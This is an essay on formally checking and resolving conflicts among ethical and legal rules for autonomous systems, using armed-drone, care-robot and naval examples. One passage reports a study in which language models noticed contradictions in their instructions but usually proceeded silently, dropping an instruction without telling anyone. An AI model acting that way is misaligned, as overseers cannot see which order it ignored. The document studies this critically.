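Feng and colleagues introduced N-Check, a method for checking SLEEC rules, in a paper that precisely defines five flaws such rules can have. The definitions refer to courses of events, which are timed records of what happens and what the sensors read. Let *R* be a set of rules and *L*(*R*) the set of all courses of events that obey every rule in *R*. Let *T* be the courses of events that trigger a particular rule *r*, *P* those that achieve a purpose of the system, and *H* those that contain a certain harm.

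| Flaw | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | nothing can trigger *r* without a breach of some rule | *L*(*R*) ∩ *T* = ∅ |
| Situational conflict | in some situation, *r* applies and every way of continuing breaks a rule | there is a history *h* that triggers *r* with no breach so far, and no continuation of *h* is in *L*(*R*) |
| Redundancy | removing *r* permits nothing new | *L*(*R* without *r*) ⊆ *L*(*R*) |
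| Over-restriction | no way of obeying the rules achieves the purpose | *L*(*R*) ∩ *P* = ∅ |
| Insufficiency | the harm can happen although the agent obeys every rule | *L*(*R*) ∩ *H* ≠ ∅ |

The three orders contain a situational conflict, because C1 is compatible with the other two away from hospitals or when the radio is available. If C2 and C3 applied unconditionally to every convoy, the conflict would become vacuous. The drone could then comply only by never identifying a convoy, and a planning program that searched for full compliance might point the camera away from the road.

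The history *h* in a situational conflict may come with fixed facts about the future, such as that the convoy will stay beside the hospital. These facts must not include what the agent does next, because the conflict has to be unavoidable whatever the agent chooses. Timing alone can create such a conflict. In a care-robot example from Calinescu and colleagues, the robot must not call the emergency services for four minutes if a person who has fallen refuses help, but it must call them within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules.

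A redundant rule can cause problems when the rule that covers it changes. Suppose a fourth order forbids attacks near a hospital for five minutes after an identification. C2 already covers this, so the order has no effect. But if a commander later shortened C2 to two minutes, the forgotten order would still make the drone wait five minutes near hospitals.

The care robot's rules are also over-restrictive. They forbid it to call for help without the person's assent, which an unconscious person cannot give, so they prevent the call when it is most needed. A military rule that protected only soldiers with raised hands would be insufficient for a similar reason. An unconscious soldier cannot raise his hands, so a drone could attack him without breaking the rule, even though the law protects him.

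Engineers have to run these checks in the right order because a conflict can hide other flaws. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, a companion paper by Feng and colleagues, puts vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restriction, and redundancy last. Suppose every identification of a convoy leads to a breach. Then no course of events that obeys the rules contains an identification, or a massacre that follows one. The insufficiency check would report that the rules prevent the massacre, when they only make identification impossible.

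### Drafting flaws and moral dilemmas

None of these definitions refers to right or wrong, so a checker cannot distinguish a mistake in the rules from a true moral dilemma. The conflict between the three orders is almost certainly a mistake. The planner who wrote C1 probably assumed the radio would work, and would accept a later report if the drone kept the convoy in sight. Adding another "otherwise" clause would remove the conflict with little downside for anyone.

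Rewording the rules does not help in a dilemma. Suppose a convoy's rockets will hit a village in ten minutes, and any attack on the convoy will kill patients in a hospital. The law may permit one of the choices, and an order may settle which one a drone makes. The rules would then be consistent, but people the commander had good reason to protect would still die.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives two medical examples of conflicting rules. In the first, a high-risk patient asks the system to stop monitoring and refuses to let it alert anyone, while another rule requires it to notify a caregiver. Whichever rule gives way, the patient loses either privacy or protection. In the second, the patient switches to partial monitoring just after the system has started tracking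 them outdoors. One rule then forbids the tracking and another requires it within five minutes. This looks like a drafting flaw, because the rules didn't specify that a change of consent cancels a task already under way, but both cases have the same formal label, situational conflict.

A dilemma can also exist when the rules don't conflict. If the drone's orders do not mention the village, holding fire obeys them all and the checker reports no conflict. People therefore have to ask what each rule was for and whether any available act would serve all those purposes. Calinescu and colleagues accept that there may be no such act, and count cancelling a project as a valid outcome when its developers cannot agree on a workable set of rules.

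### How the combinations multiply

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples.

| Rules | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 741 | 9,139 |
| 57 | 1,596 | 29,260 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |

A lawyer who spent one minute on each pair of rules in a set of 200 would need about 41 eight-hour days to read every pair, and nearly 12 working years to read every triple at the same rate. Adding one more rule creates 200 new pairs and 19,900 new triples.

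People struggle to find conflicts by hand even among a few dozen rules. In an experiment in the companion paper by Feng and colleagues, a lawyer and a doctor followed a systematic procedure, without automatic checks, to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia. A later check found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, and the paper concludes that manual validation was infeasible with so many rules. Software can also produce rules faster than people can review them. The method of Silva Junior and colleagues turns each task in a design into as many as four SLEEC rules, so a system with 50 tasks could have 200 rules before a lawyer added any.

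Comparing pairs automatically is quick but would miss the conflict among the three orders. According to Calinescu and colleagues, one of the two main tools for SLEEC works this way. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that react to events over time, and uses a program called FDR to find pairs that clash. N-Check instead examines the whole set at once. For each rule, it checks whether any course of events can trigger that rule without breaking any of the others. Finding vacuous conflicts among 200 rules this way takes 200 checks, and nobody has to pick out the triples. But each check involves all 200 rules, so it is harder than checking a pair.

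### How N-Check works

LEGOS-SLEEC is the tool that carries out the method. It works in five steps:

1. It rewrites each exception as a condition, so that "unless" disappears.
2. It translates the rules into FOL\*, a form of first-order logic in which "every" and "some" range over events and sensor readings, each with a time.
3. It adds a statement that depends on the flaw. For a vacuous conflict the statement is that the rule's trigger occurs. For redundancy, the tool removes the rule and adds that something breaches it. For over-restriction it adds the purpose, and for insufficiency the harm.
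4. It runs a satisfiability check, in which a program called LEGOS searches for a course of events that meets all the conditions. The result is either an example or a proof that none exists.
5. It turns the example or the proof into a diagnosis that lawyers and other users can read.

In step 2, C1 becomes roughly this, with times in minutes:

For every identification at time *t*, there is an attack at some time *a* with *t* ≤ *a* ≤ *t* + 10, or a handover at some time *h* with *t* + 10 ≤ *h* ≤ *t* + 15.

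In the insufficiency check, an example reveals a problem with the rules, because it shows that the harm can happen while the agent obeys every rule. In the checks for vacuous conflict, redundancy and over-restriction, a proof that no example exists reveals a problem.

Situational conflicts need a different approach because they exist when there is *some* history for which *every* continuation fails, and a single search for an example cannot establish that. The tool therefore looks for a moment at which a rule is triggered but its response is already blocked. A duty to attack within ten minutes is blocked if a ban on attacking covers all ten minutes and the ban has no alternative. If the rule has an "otherwise" clause, the fallback must be blocked as well. These definitions are circular, since whether one duty has an alternative depends on whether another is blocked, so the solver expands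 them only as far as necessary.

For the three orders, the search should find an identification at minute 0 with both conditions true. The tool then adds that situation as a fact and runs the check again to get a proof:

1. From C1: there is an attack between minutes 0 and 10, or a handover between minutes 10 and 15.
2. From C2 and the hospital: there is no attack between minutes 0 and 10.
3. From lines 1 and 2: there is a handover between minutes 10 and 15.
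4. From C3 and the radio silence: there is no handover between minutes 0 and 15.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other.

The tool finds the conflicting rules by starting at the contradiction and working back through the lines it depends on, which here lead to C1, C2 and C3. If the drone also had an order to photograph every convoy, the diagnosis would leave it out because the contradiction doesn't depend on it. The tool also highlights the words involved, in this case the trigger, the two conditions and the time limits, so the drafters can see that shortening C3 would be enough to resolve the conflict.

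The search for situational conflicts can miss some. Suppose the drone must fire, and may do so only between minutes 5 and 10. It must also descend for a closer look by minute 4, and descending starts a ten-minute ban on firing. At minute 0 a breach is already unavoidable, but the search does not report the situation because no ban yet covers the firing window. It could find the conflict only once the drone descends. Feng and colleagues call such conflicts transitive and leave them to future work. A report of no situational conflicts is therefore less conclusive than a report of no vacuous ones, which comes with a proof.

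### Results on 233 civilian rules

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, none of them a weapon. The systems included a care robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, a hospital triage system, a factory robot and a program that checks contracts for compliance with data protection law. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, between 15 and 39 for each system, and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them.

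| Flaw | Confirmed by the rule writers | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

The confirmed flaws in the table add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The difference of six may come from how the two counts treated the six spurious reports. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 for the same number of rules, without explaining the discrepancy. By any of these counts, the tool found real problems that a careful team had missed.

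Each situational conflict involved two or three rules, so conflicts like the one among the three orders do occur in practice. Each also depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could measure. This does not quite support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the rules conflict only in highly limited circumstances. If a conflict needed three independent yes-or-no conditions and each was true half the time, it would arise in one case out of eight. Rarity is also less reassuring in war than in a care home, because an enemy who guessed the drone's orders could deliberately park beside a hospital.

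The teams fixed most flaws in the same session. About 60% of their changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% removed one, and 7% merged rules. This suggests that missing rules were a bigger problem than contradictory ones.

The evaluation is limited because it had no control group and the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in developing the method. The rule writers thought that using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. Military rules might be harder to debug this way. The civilian teams could meet to settle what each rule was for, but the treaties, the rules of engagement and the mission order have different authors, some of whom the drone's programmers may never meet.

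### How far checking can scale

LEGOS-SLEEC took between about 20 and 50 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop. The time did not depend much on the number of rules. A set of 39 rules took 30 seconds, one of 29 took 46, and one of 15 took 25. This is encouraging, but none of the sets came close to 200 rules, and there are theoretical reasons for caution.

The coNP-completeness that Troquard and colleagues found applies even to rules without deadlines. The definition of a blocked duty adds to the difficulty because its formula, written out in full, would grow exponentially with the number of duties. The tool therefore expands the formula piece by piece. This works well when most rules are largely unrelated, but it may not when hundreds of orders share a trigger such as "target identified".

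A more basic limit, closely related to the halting problem, is that no algorithm can settle every question in first-order logic. SLEEC rules use only a small part of that logic, and the nine systems caused no trouble, but the method does not limit the number of events or the length of time it considers. Users should set a cut-off and treat a run that reaches it as a failure, because an unfinished search proves nothing.

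Repairing a set of conflicting rules can be harder than detecting the conflict. Keeping as many rules as possible means finding the largest consistent subset, which is NP-hard in general, even in a very simple logic, so programs find a reasonably large subset instead. Keeping the most rules would be a poor goal for a weapon anyway, since the one rule it dropped might be the one that protects hospitals.

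*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* argues that these measures leave out much of the work. People find most laws easy to follow because lawyers and courts interpret them, so the effort of following a law is hard to state on its own. Similarly, the 30 seconds on a laptop don't include the time somebody spent deciding what counts as near a hospital. Developing, collecting and evaluating the nine civilian sets took about 140 hours of human work.

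### Mission orders as a naval ontology

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), from a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a way to check the orders for a whole mission before a robot sets out. Raytheon, which makes missiles, paid for the work.

The method uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. In this ontology, a mission has goals, a goal has constraints and possible outcomes, and a vehicle has the features a mission needs.

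Planners first draw the mission as a diagram of phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or exception, and each outcome leads to another phase or ends the mission. Exceptions include actual or expected violations of an ethical constraint. The planners write the diagram in a command language that people can read and software can convert for different robots. A program then turns the orders into short subject-predicate-object statements. The ontology editor Protégé checks these statements for contradictions, and database queries test whether the mission meets its prerequisites and the rules of engagement. The last step is to simulate the mission.

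The preference for simple diagrams came from experience. In the 1990s the school's underwater robot *Phoenix* ran on predicate logic, and the researchers found that they could not, in general, prove that a mission written this way was correct. Its successor, *Aries*, moved between a fixed set of states, so they could check every possible outcome and prove that each mission did what they intended. A mission with eight phases, three outcomes per phase and no repeated phases has at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences, which a computer can check almost instantly. Repeated tasks, such as searching an area, need a limit on time or attempts to keep the number of sequences finite.

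Unlike the three orders, the diagram always gives the robot a next step. If the drone could neither attack nor hand over, the phase would end in an exception, and the drone might hold and wait for instructions, which would still breach C1. The check would probably miss this breach unless someone had written C1's deadlines into the ontology as constraints. The naval method is good at showing that a mission has no dead ends, but N-Check is better at finding duties that clash over time.

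Brutzman and colleagues conclude that people can now control robots at great distances through well-defined orders and secure data. However, they demonstrated this only in simulation, using four scenarios that ranged from rescuing a sailor who has fallen overboard to stopping pirates. The simulations show that planners can write such orders and software can process them, but not that a robot at sea would recognise a pirate.

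### Help from language models

A checker treats the names in the rules as labels without meaning. If a lawyer writes `nearHospital` and a planner writes `medicalSiteClose`, the software treats them as two unrelated conditions. It also does not detect the conflict between a rule that requires a robot to mute all notifications when its battery is low and another that requires it to warn the user at the same moment.

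In their companion paper, Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to suggest such connections, for example that one event contradicts another or that two conditions can never both be true. A filter removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and people reviewed the rest. For the nine civilian systems, the model proposed 103 connections, and the reviewers accepted 53. Adding these to the rules revealed 13 new flaws, including six vacuous conflicts in rule sets previously proved to have none. The earlier proofs were sound, but they didn't take into account what the names in the rules meant.

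About half of the suggestions were wrong, and a wrong suggestion can hide a conflict as well as waste time. If a tired reviewer accepted the suggestion that `nearHospital` and `radioSilence` are never true together, the report would omit the conflict among the three orders. The people who approve such connections need to be as careful as those who approve the rules. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would also be more likely to trust them.

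Language models can also explain conflicts to people who do not read logic. FDR reports a conflict as a list of events and clock ticks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave such lists to a language model together with the rules and a description of the system. The model described the situation in plain English and suggested two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to fix faulty sets of four rules. Each group fixed only two rules without the model, but all four rules with it, within the 25-minute limit and in one case in half that time. The study is too small to show how large the benefit is, and it did not measure whether the repaired rules still expressed what the people who wrote them wanted.

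Some of the improvement may come from a clearer report. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the LEGOS-SLEEC diagnosis down to the conditions that appear in the conflicting rules, without using a language model. In a test with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, the average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by about 40%. Part of that gain came from a new editor that autocompletes event names.

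A language model used in place of formal rules may detect a conflict in its instructions without reporting it. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested models on instructions that contained contradictory requirements. Qwen2.5-32B found conflicts almost every time when asked to look for them in instructions with more than two, but when simply given the task, it usually carried on without mentioning them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% of cases with five or six. These models are old, and current ones may report conflicts more often. But the gap between detecting and reporting is worrying for a weapon, because a commander would see the drone act and not know which order it had dropped.

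### What a clean result leaves open

In one of the naval scenarios, the order to counterattack hostile warships is consistent with the order never to attack a hospital ship, but an enemy makes a hospital ship give off the radio and radar signals of a warship. In one version, a swarm of robots reacts at once to the false signals and attacks the ship. Brutzman and colleagues call this a war crime, although a genuine mistake may lack the intent that the crime requires. In the other version, people have to confirm what the ship is and authorise any lethal force, and checking the ship's identity prevents the attack.

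The checker also accounts for physical limits only if someone encodes them. Otherwise, it treats the drone as able to attack at any moment, so it would approve C1 even if the flight to the convoy took 14 minutes. It would also approve orders to destroy two convoys when the drone has only one bomb.

Rules with vague terms can easily pass the check. A rule that forbids a strike whenever `harmExcessive` is true conflicts with another rule only if that rule requires the strike. The software tests both values of `harmExcessive` without using any definition of how many deaths would make it true, so the check doesn't make proportionality any easier to judge. Using the same name can even hide a disagreement, for example if one author takes `nearHospital` to mean within 100 metres and another takes it to mean within a kilometre.

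A machine may also not follow its rules, even if they are consistent. Calinescu and colleagues check for this in a separate stage, in which engineers compare a model of the robot with its rules. In their example, a care robot has consistent rules, one of which requires it to call for help within four minutes of a fall. It breaks that rule because its designers have let it finish fetching ingredients for dinner first.

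Missing rules are harder still to find. The insufficiency check can show that a harm remains possible only if someone has listed that harm. People who didn't think of surrender when writing the rules may not think of it when listing harms either. A repaired version of the three orders could then pass every check and still let a drone attack a convoy whose crew stood beside the trucks with their hands up. Calinescu and colleagues quote Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and they see a need for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. Until such criteria exist, it would help if the harms were listed by people who did not write the rules, including some whose job is to think like the enemy.

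## Resolving conflicts by priority and by cost

When redrafting cannot remove a conflict between rules, someone has to decide which rule yields. Lawyers traditionally rank the rules. Engineers have also tried assigning a numerical penalty to breaking each rule and having software search for the plan with the lowest total penalty. The difference matters when a rule protects lives, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty, while nothing lower in a ranking can outweigh the rule at the top.

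### Three maxims that can disagree

Lawyers resolve many conflicts between rules with three maxims. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority (*lex superior*), a specific rule over a general one (*lex specialis*), and a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Under *lex superior*, a treaty prevails over a mission order. *Lex specialis* helps explain why killing in war can be lawful. In a 1996 opinion, which the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) quotes, the International Court of Justice held that the human right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines which killings are arbitrary.

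In a hypothetical case, a commander's rules of engagement from March forbid attacks on rocket launchers within 200 metres of a school. In June the same commander orders drones to attack every launcher in a certain valley. A drone then finds a launcher in the valley, 150 metres from a school. Both rules come from the same commander, so the conflict can't be resolved by rank. Under the maxim that the more specific rule prevails, the March rule applies and the drone should hold fire, but under the maxim that the later rule prevails, the June order applies and it should attack.

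Legal writers disagree about whether an earlier specific rule prevails over a later general one. Guarinoni, in *Después, mas alto y excepcional*, tabulates the ways two maxims can conflict and lets the specific rule prevail in this case, which would protect the school. The legal theorists Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio thought that sometimes the later rule prevails and sometimes the more specific one does. Guarinoni replies that when the later rule seems to prevail, the interpreter has already decided that the older rule was not really an exception. The International Law Commission says the choice depends on the context.

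Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, give software a definite answer, the opposite of Guarinoni's. In their calculus, a later instruction about the same act defeats an earlier one wherever both apply, so the drone would attack. They call the preference for specific rules a red herring because it seems to work only where there is no real conflict. For example, someone who must cook but must not cook vegetables can cook something else. Likewise, a drone with orders to destroy *a* launcher could choose one far from the school. The June order covers *every* launcher, so the drone cannot avoid the conflict this way, and the later order prevails.

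Olson and colleagues, whose work the US Air Force funded, wanted to track what one person currently wants as that person gives new instructions. The latest instruction is a good guide to that in a kitchen, but a worse one in a military headquarters, where whoever drafted the June order may never have read the March rules. For weapons, it would be safer if a later general order left earlier protections in place unless it expressly repealed them.

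Logic does not require any of these conventions. Guarinoni points out that a legal system without the maxims would not contradict itself. Carpentier, in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, finds a similar view in the late work of the jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a conflict can be solved only if the law happens to contain a rule for solving it. The maxims can also fail to resolve a conflict. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* gives the example of a ban on stopping in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights. The two rules clash at a red light outside a base, but neither is a special case of the other.

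What happens to the losing rule also matters. According to Guarinoni, a rule that loses to a higher or later one stops being valid, while a rule that loses to a more specific one still applies everywhere else. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent must permanently drop some of its conflicting rules, and offers a way to choose which ones that works with several ranking policies. That could suit a shop assistant with contradictory instructions, but a drone that permanently dropped its rule protecting hospitals to settle one conflict would have no such rule when it encountered the next hospital.

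### Compiling a ranking into exceptions

A program that applies each rule separately has nowhere to put a ranking, so programmers write it into the rules themselves. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, describe the usual method. They take the conditions that appear in the higher rule but not in the lower one, and let the lower rule apply only if the program cannot prove them. In the school case, the two rules are:

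launcher ∧ nearSchool → do not attack

launcher ∧ inValley → attack

If the school rule ranks higher, the order to attack becomes

launcher ∧ inValley ∧ ~nearSchool → attack

where ~ is negation as failure. Beside the school, only the ban now applies. If the order ranks higher, the ban receives ~inValley instead, and every school in the valley loses its protection. Either way the drone needs no ranking in flight.

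The method goes wrong if the higher rule has two extra conditions and a programmer follows the published instructions literally. Take the hospital rule, with *h* for a hospital, *m* for misuse and *w* for an unheeded warning. A permission to attack when *h*, *m* and *w* all hold should rank above the general ban. The method negates the extra conditions one by one:

*h* ∧ ~*m* ∧ ~*w* → do not attack

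The ban now lapses when *either* condition is true, so the drone could fire without warning if there were a mortar on the roof. Besold and colleagues' examples have only one extra condition in each higher rule, so the problem does not appear in them. The fix is to represent the whole exception with a single variable *e*, which is true only when *m* and *w* both hold, and to write the ban as *h* ∧ ~*e* → do not attack.

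Besold and colleagues also rank every permission above any prohibition of the same act. This does little harm in their test case, a football-playing robot, but in a weapon it would let a permission in the rules of engagement override a treaty ban, which reverses the order of the layers. They leave conflicts between a legal code and a moral code to future work.

### Rankings that form a circle

Several people usually have a say in the ranking, and their views may not combine into one. The three orders about the convoy, from the discussion of how to find conflicts, are a convenient test. They require the drone to attack the convoy or hand it over, forbid an attack near the hospital, and forbid radio transmissions. The drone can obey any two of them but not all three. Suppose that three officers rank them as follows:

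| Officer | Most important | Next | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser | spare the hospital | deal with the convoy | keep radio silence |
| Planner | deal with the convoy | keep radio silence | spare the hospital |
| Signals officer | keep radio silence | spare the hospital | deal with the convoy |

Each officer's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular. Two of the three officers put the hospital above the convoy, two put the convoy above radio silence, and two put radio silence above the hospital. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the 18th century.

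Software that applies such a ranking one pair at a time would still produce an answer. It would drop the lower-ranked order in the first pair it compared, and the other two orders could then remain in force.

| First pair compared | Order dropped | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and convoy | deal with the convoy | holds fire and stays silent |
| Convoy and radio silence | keep radio silence | holds fire, then hands over the convoy |
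| Radio silence and hospital | spare the hospital | attacks beside the hospital |

The order of two lines in a file could therefore determine whether patients die. A program can easily find circular rankings before a mission, but people have to break them. The best way to break this one is to take the hospital rule out of the vote, because officers have no authority to rank a treaty below their own orders. The commander then has to choose only between the convoy and radio silence.

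A coalition may have no single commander above everyone who writes its rules. Tonkov observes that even ordinary legal systems no longer form simple vertical hierarchies. Before sharing a drone, allies would have to agree on a common ranking of their rules, or let it attack only when all their rules permit it.

### Hierarchies of soft constraints

Sorting many rules into levels is easier than ranking every pair. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024) do this with a constraint hierarchy in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*. Hard constraints must always hold and stay outside the hierarchy. The other rules are soft constraints, which the program may relax. The hierarchy places them on levels *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, with the most important on *H*₁.

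The program considers every set of soft constraints that is consistent with the known facts. It compares two sets at the highest priority level where they differ, and prefers one if it keeps every constraint the other keeps at that level and at least one more. An act is obligatory if every best set implies it, and forbidden if every best set rules it out. In one example, a driver is behind another car. The top level forbids overtaking in a danger zone, the middle level requires overtaking if the other car appears obstructed, and the bottom level forbids overtaking in general.

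| Known facts | Levels kept | Overtaking is |
|---|---|---|
| None | all three | forbidden |
| The other car appears obstructed | top and middle | obligatory |
| It appears obstructed and is in a danger zone | top and bottom | forbidden |

The answer changes twice as facts arrive, so Fungwacharakorn and colleagues generate an explanation as a short exchange of arguments, each citing the fact that changed the result. An officer who saw a drone prepare to attack and then turn away would want a similar explanation.

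In a hierarchy, no number of lower-level rules can justify breaking a higher-level one. If the ban on attacking hospitals is on the top level, a hundred mission orders on the next level cannot override it. This is an advantage over assigning numerical penalties to violations, though it depends on putting each rule on the right level. When one rule requires an act and another on the same level forbids it, the act is neither obligatory nor forbidden. Whether a drone then fires depends on whether its designer counted an act as permitted whenever no rule forbids it (weak permission) or only when a rule explicitly allows it (strong permission).

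Finding the best sets is a version of partial MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying all the hard constraints and as many soft ones as possible. Like finding the largest consistent subset of rules, it can be slow in large cases, although good solvers exist.

### A price for each broken rule

Ranking rules does not settle how much risk of breaking an important rule is worth taking to keep a minor one. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) addressed this by giving each rule a weight and having the agent plan to minimize the expected cost of violations.

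They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** *p* means that *p* is true at every step, **F** *p* that it is true at some future step, **X** *p* that it is true at the next step, and *p* **U** *q* that *p* holds until *q* does. "Never strike a hospital", for instance, would be **G** ¬strikeHospital. The planner then works as follows:

1. Engineers describe the world as a set of states, with the probability of each outcome of each action. This is a Markov decision process.
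2. A program translates every rule into an automaton, which keeps track of how the events so far bear on that rule.
3. At each step, the planner chooses an action and also decides, for each rule, whether to keep or suspend it. A suspended rule's automaton stands still, and the rule's weight goes on the bill.
4. The planner multiplies a cost incurred at step *t* by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. Later violations therefore count for less, and an endless series of them has a finite total.
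5. It searches for the policy, a choice of action for every situation, with the lowest expected bill.

If *W*ₜ is the total weight of the rules suspended at step *t*, the planner minimises the expected value of

*W*₀ + γ*W*₁ + γ²*W*₂ + …

The test used a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with γ = 0.99. The robot had up to four rules: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and do not injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

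| Situation | Expected costs | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits |
| Broken glass; the robot cannot warn anyone | leave it for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums and accepts the damage |
| Broken glass; the person at risk may be on the phone | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | interrupts the call |

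The 5,001 comes from one step of dirt plus a 12.5% chance that the person walks into the room and is injured (1 + 0.125 × 40,000). In a fourth scenario, the robot had only the cleaning rule, which it could not fully obey because the person kept making messes. It occasionally suspended the rule to recharge, since an empty battery would have ended the cleaning permanently.

These scenarios showed that the method could produce sensible trade-offs when the rules could not all be obeyed. They did not test whether the weights were right, because the designers had chosen the weights. Each extra rule also doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations at every step. Four rules give 16 combinations, but the 39 rules in the largest civilian set from the N-Check tests would give about 550 billion. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that the method soon becomes intractable and that it assumes complete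 knowledge of the probabilities.

They also call the discounting of future wrongs debatable, and in their telephone scenario the choice of discount factor, γ, can change what the robot does. There, 100 of the 103.96 is the discounted cost of leaving the glass on the floor for ever. With the same rules and weights but a γ of 0.996 instead of 0.99, that part would be 250, and the robot would vacuum the glass because doing so would have the lower cost.

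In a weapon, discounting could lead to a civilian's death. Suppose a strike is worth 10 and the penalty for killing a civilian is 1,000, but the bomb has a delayed fuse and would kill the civilian 500 steps later (just over eight minutes if a step lasts one second). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty is only about 6.6 at the time of the decision, so the planner would choose the strike.

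The penalty also depends on how long a rule is suspended, not on the harm done. Bombing a hospital might take one step, whether three people die or 300, while flying through closed airspace for a minute would take 60. If both rules had the same weight, the penalty for the flight would be about 45 times the penalty for the bombing. The designer has to correct for this in the weights or write a separate rule for each person at risk.

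### Expected cost or worst case

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) keep the weights but drop the probabilities. Their agent finds the highest violation cost each decision could incur in any situation it cannot rule out, then chooses the decision with the lowest such cost. They reject averaging the costs because the possible situations need not be equally likely.

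In their example, an emergency vehicle is behind a self-driving car. One rule requires the car to move right (weight 1), and another forbids this if a cyclist is there (weight 2). The car does not know whether there is a cyclist. Moving right might break the rule with weight 2, while staying put certainly breaks the rule with weight 1, so the car stays put. A planner that minimised expected cost would need the probability that a cyclist is there. If it were 10%, moving right would have an expected cost of only 0.2, compared with 1 for staying put, and the car would move.

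Engesser and Ciabattoni also show that better drafting can make the priority unnecessary. They rewrite the rules so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. The two conditions can never be true together, so the rules cannot conflict and can have equal weights. A rule for a drone could forbid an attack "unless the drone can rule out civilians" instead of "if civilians are present". The drone would then bear the burden of proof, as human attackers do under the treaty presumption for cases of doubt.

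Weights also handle duties that arise after a breach. A drone that launches a bomb at a hospital and then fails to divert it breaks two rules, which counts as worse than breaking only one of them, whatever positive weights the rules have. The original breach still counts, whereas some of the defeasible logics stop deriving it. To handle exceptions, the designer can give the more specific rule a higher weight. When many rules interact, however, the designer has to choose the weights carefully, and weights that worked before may no longer work once a new rule is added.

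### The mission as a competing goal

Kasenberg and Scheutz put rules ahead of other goals. A separate program may pursue a reward, but it can choose only among the actions with the lowest expected violation cost. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) also treats rules as limits on a plan, not as reasons for acting. This works as long as the mission is only a goal. But a military order to destroy a launcher is itself a rule, and once it has a weight, the planner can trade it off against the rules that protect people.

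Suppose that a drone strike is worth 10, there is a 5% chance that civilians are present, and striking with civilians present has a violation cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the drone fires. If the violation cost is 1,000, the expected cost is 50 and the drone holds fire.

More generally, let *V* be the value of the strike, *C* the violation cost and *p* the probability that civilians are present. The drone fires if *V* > *pC*, which is the same as

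*p* < *V*/*C*.

Every price therefore amounts to a threshold for acceptable risk.

| Value of strike | Violation cost | Drone fires if the chance of civilians is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | any level |

In the last row, the drone fires even if civilians are certain to be present. If they are bystanders, the attack may be lawful, depending on whether the harm is excessive. If they are the target, the attack is unlawful whatever the military gain. Because the formula treats both cases alike, a numerical penalty is the wrong model for distinction, the rule against targeting civilians. It is at best a crude model of proportionality.

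Underestimating the chance of a violation has the same effect as lowering the cost assigned to it. If the violation cost is 1,000 and a drone estimates the chance of civilians at 0.5% when it is really 5%, it calculates an expected cost of 5 instead of 50 and fires, just as it would with an accurate estimate and a violation cost of 100.

If protecting civilians is a hard constraint that forbids any risk of harming them, the drone will never fire, because no camera can reduce the probability of harm to exactly zero, even for a launcher alone in a desert. Such a constraint is equivalent to an infinite violation cost. A strict ranking has the same problem under uncertainty. If avoiding risk to civilians ranks above every mission, a one-in-a-million chance of harm is enough to forbid a strike when the alternative is to do nothing. The worst-case method would also forbid the strike, unless the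 order to attack had a higher weight than the ban.

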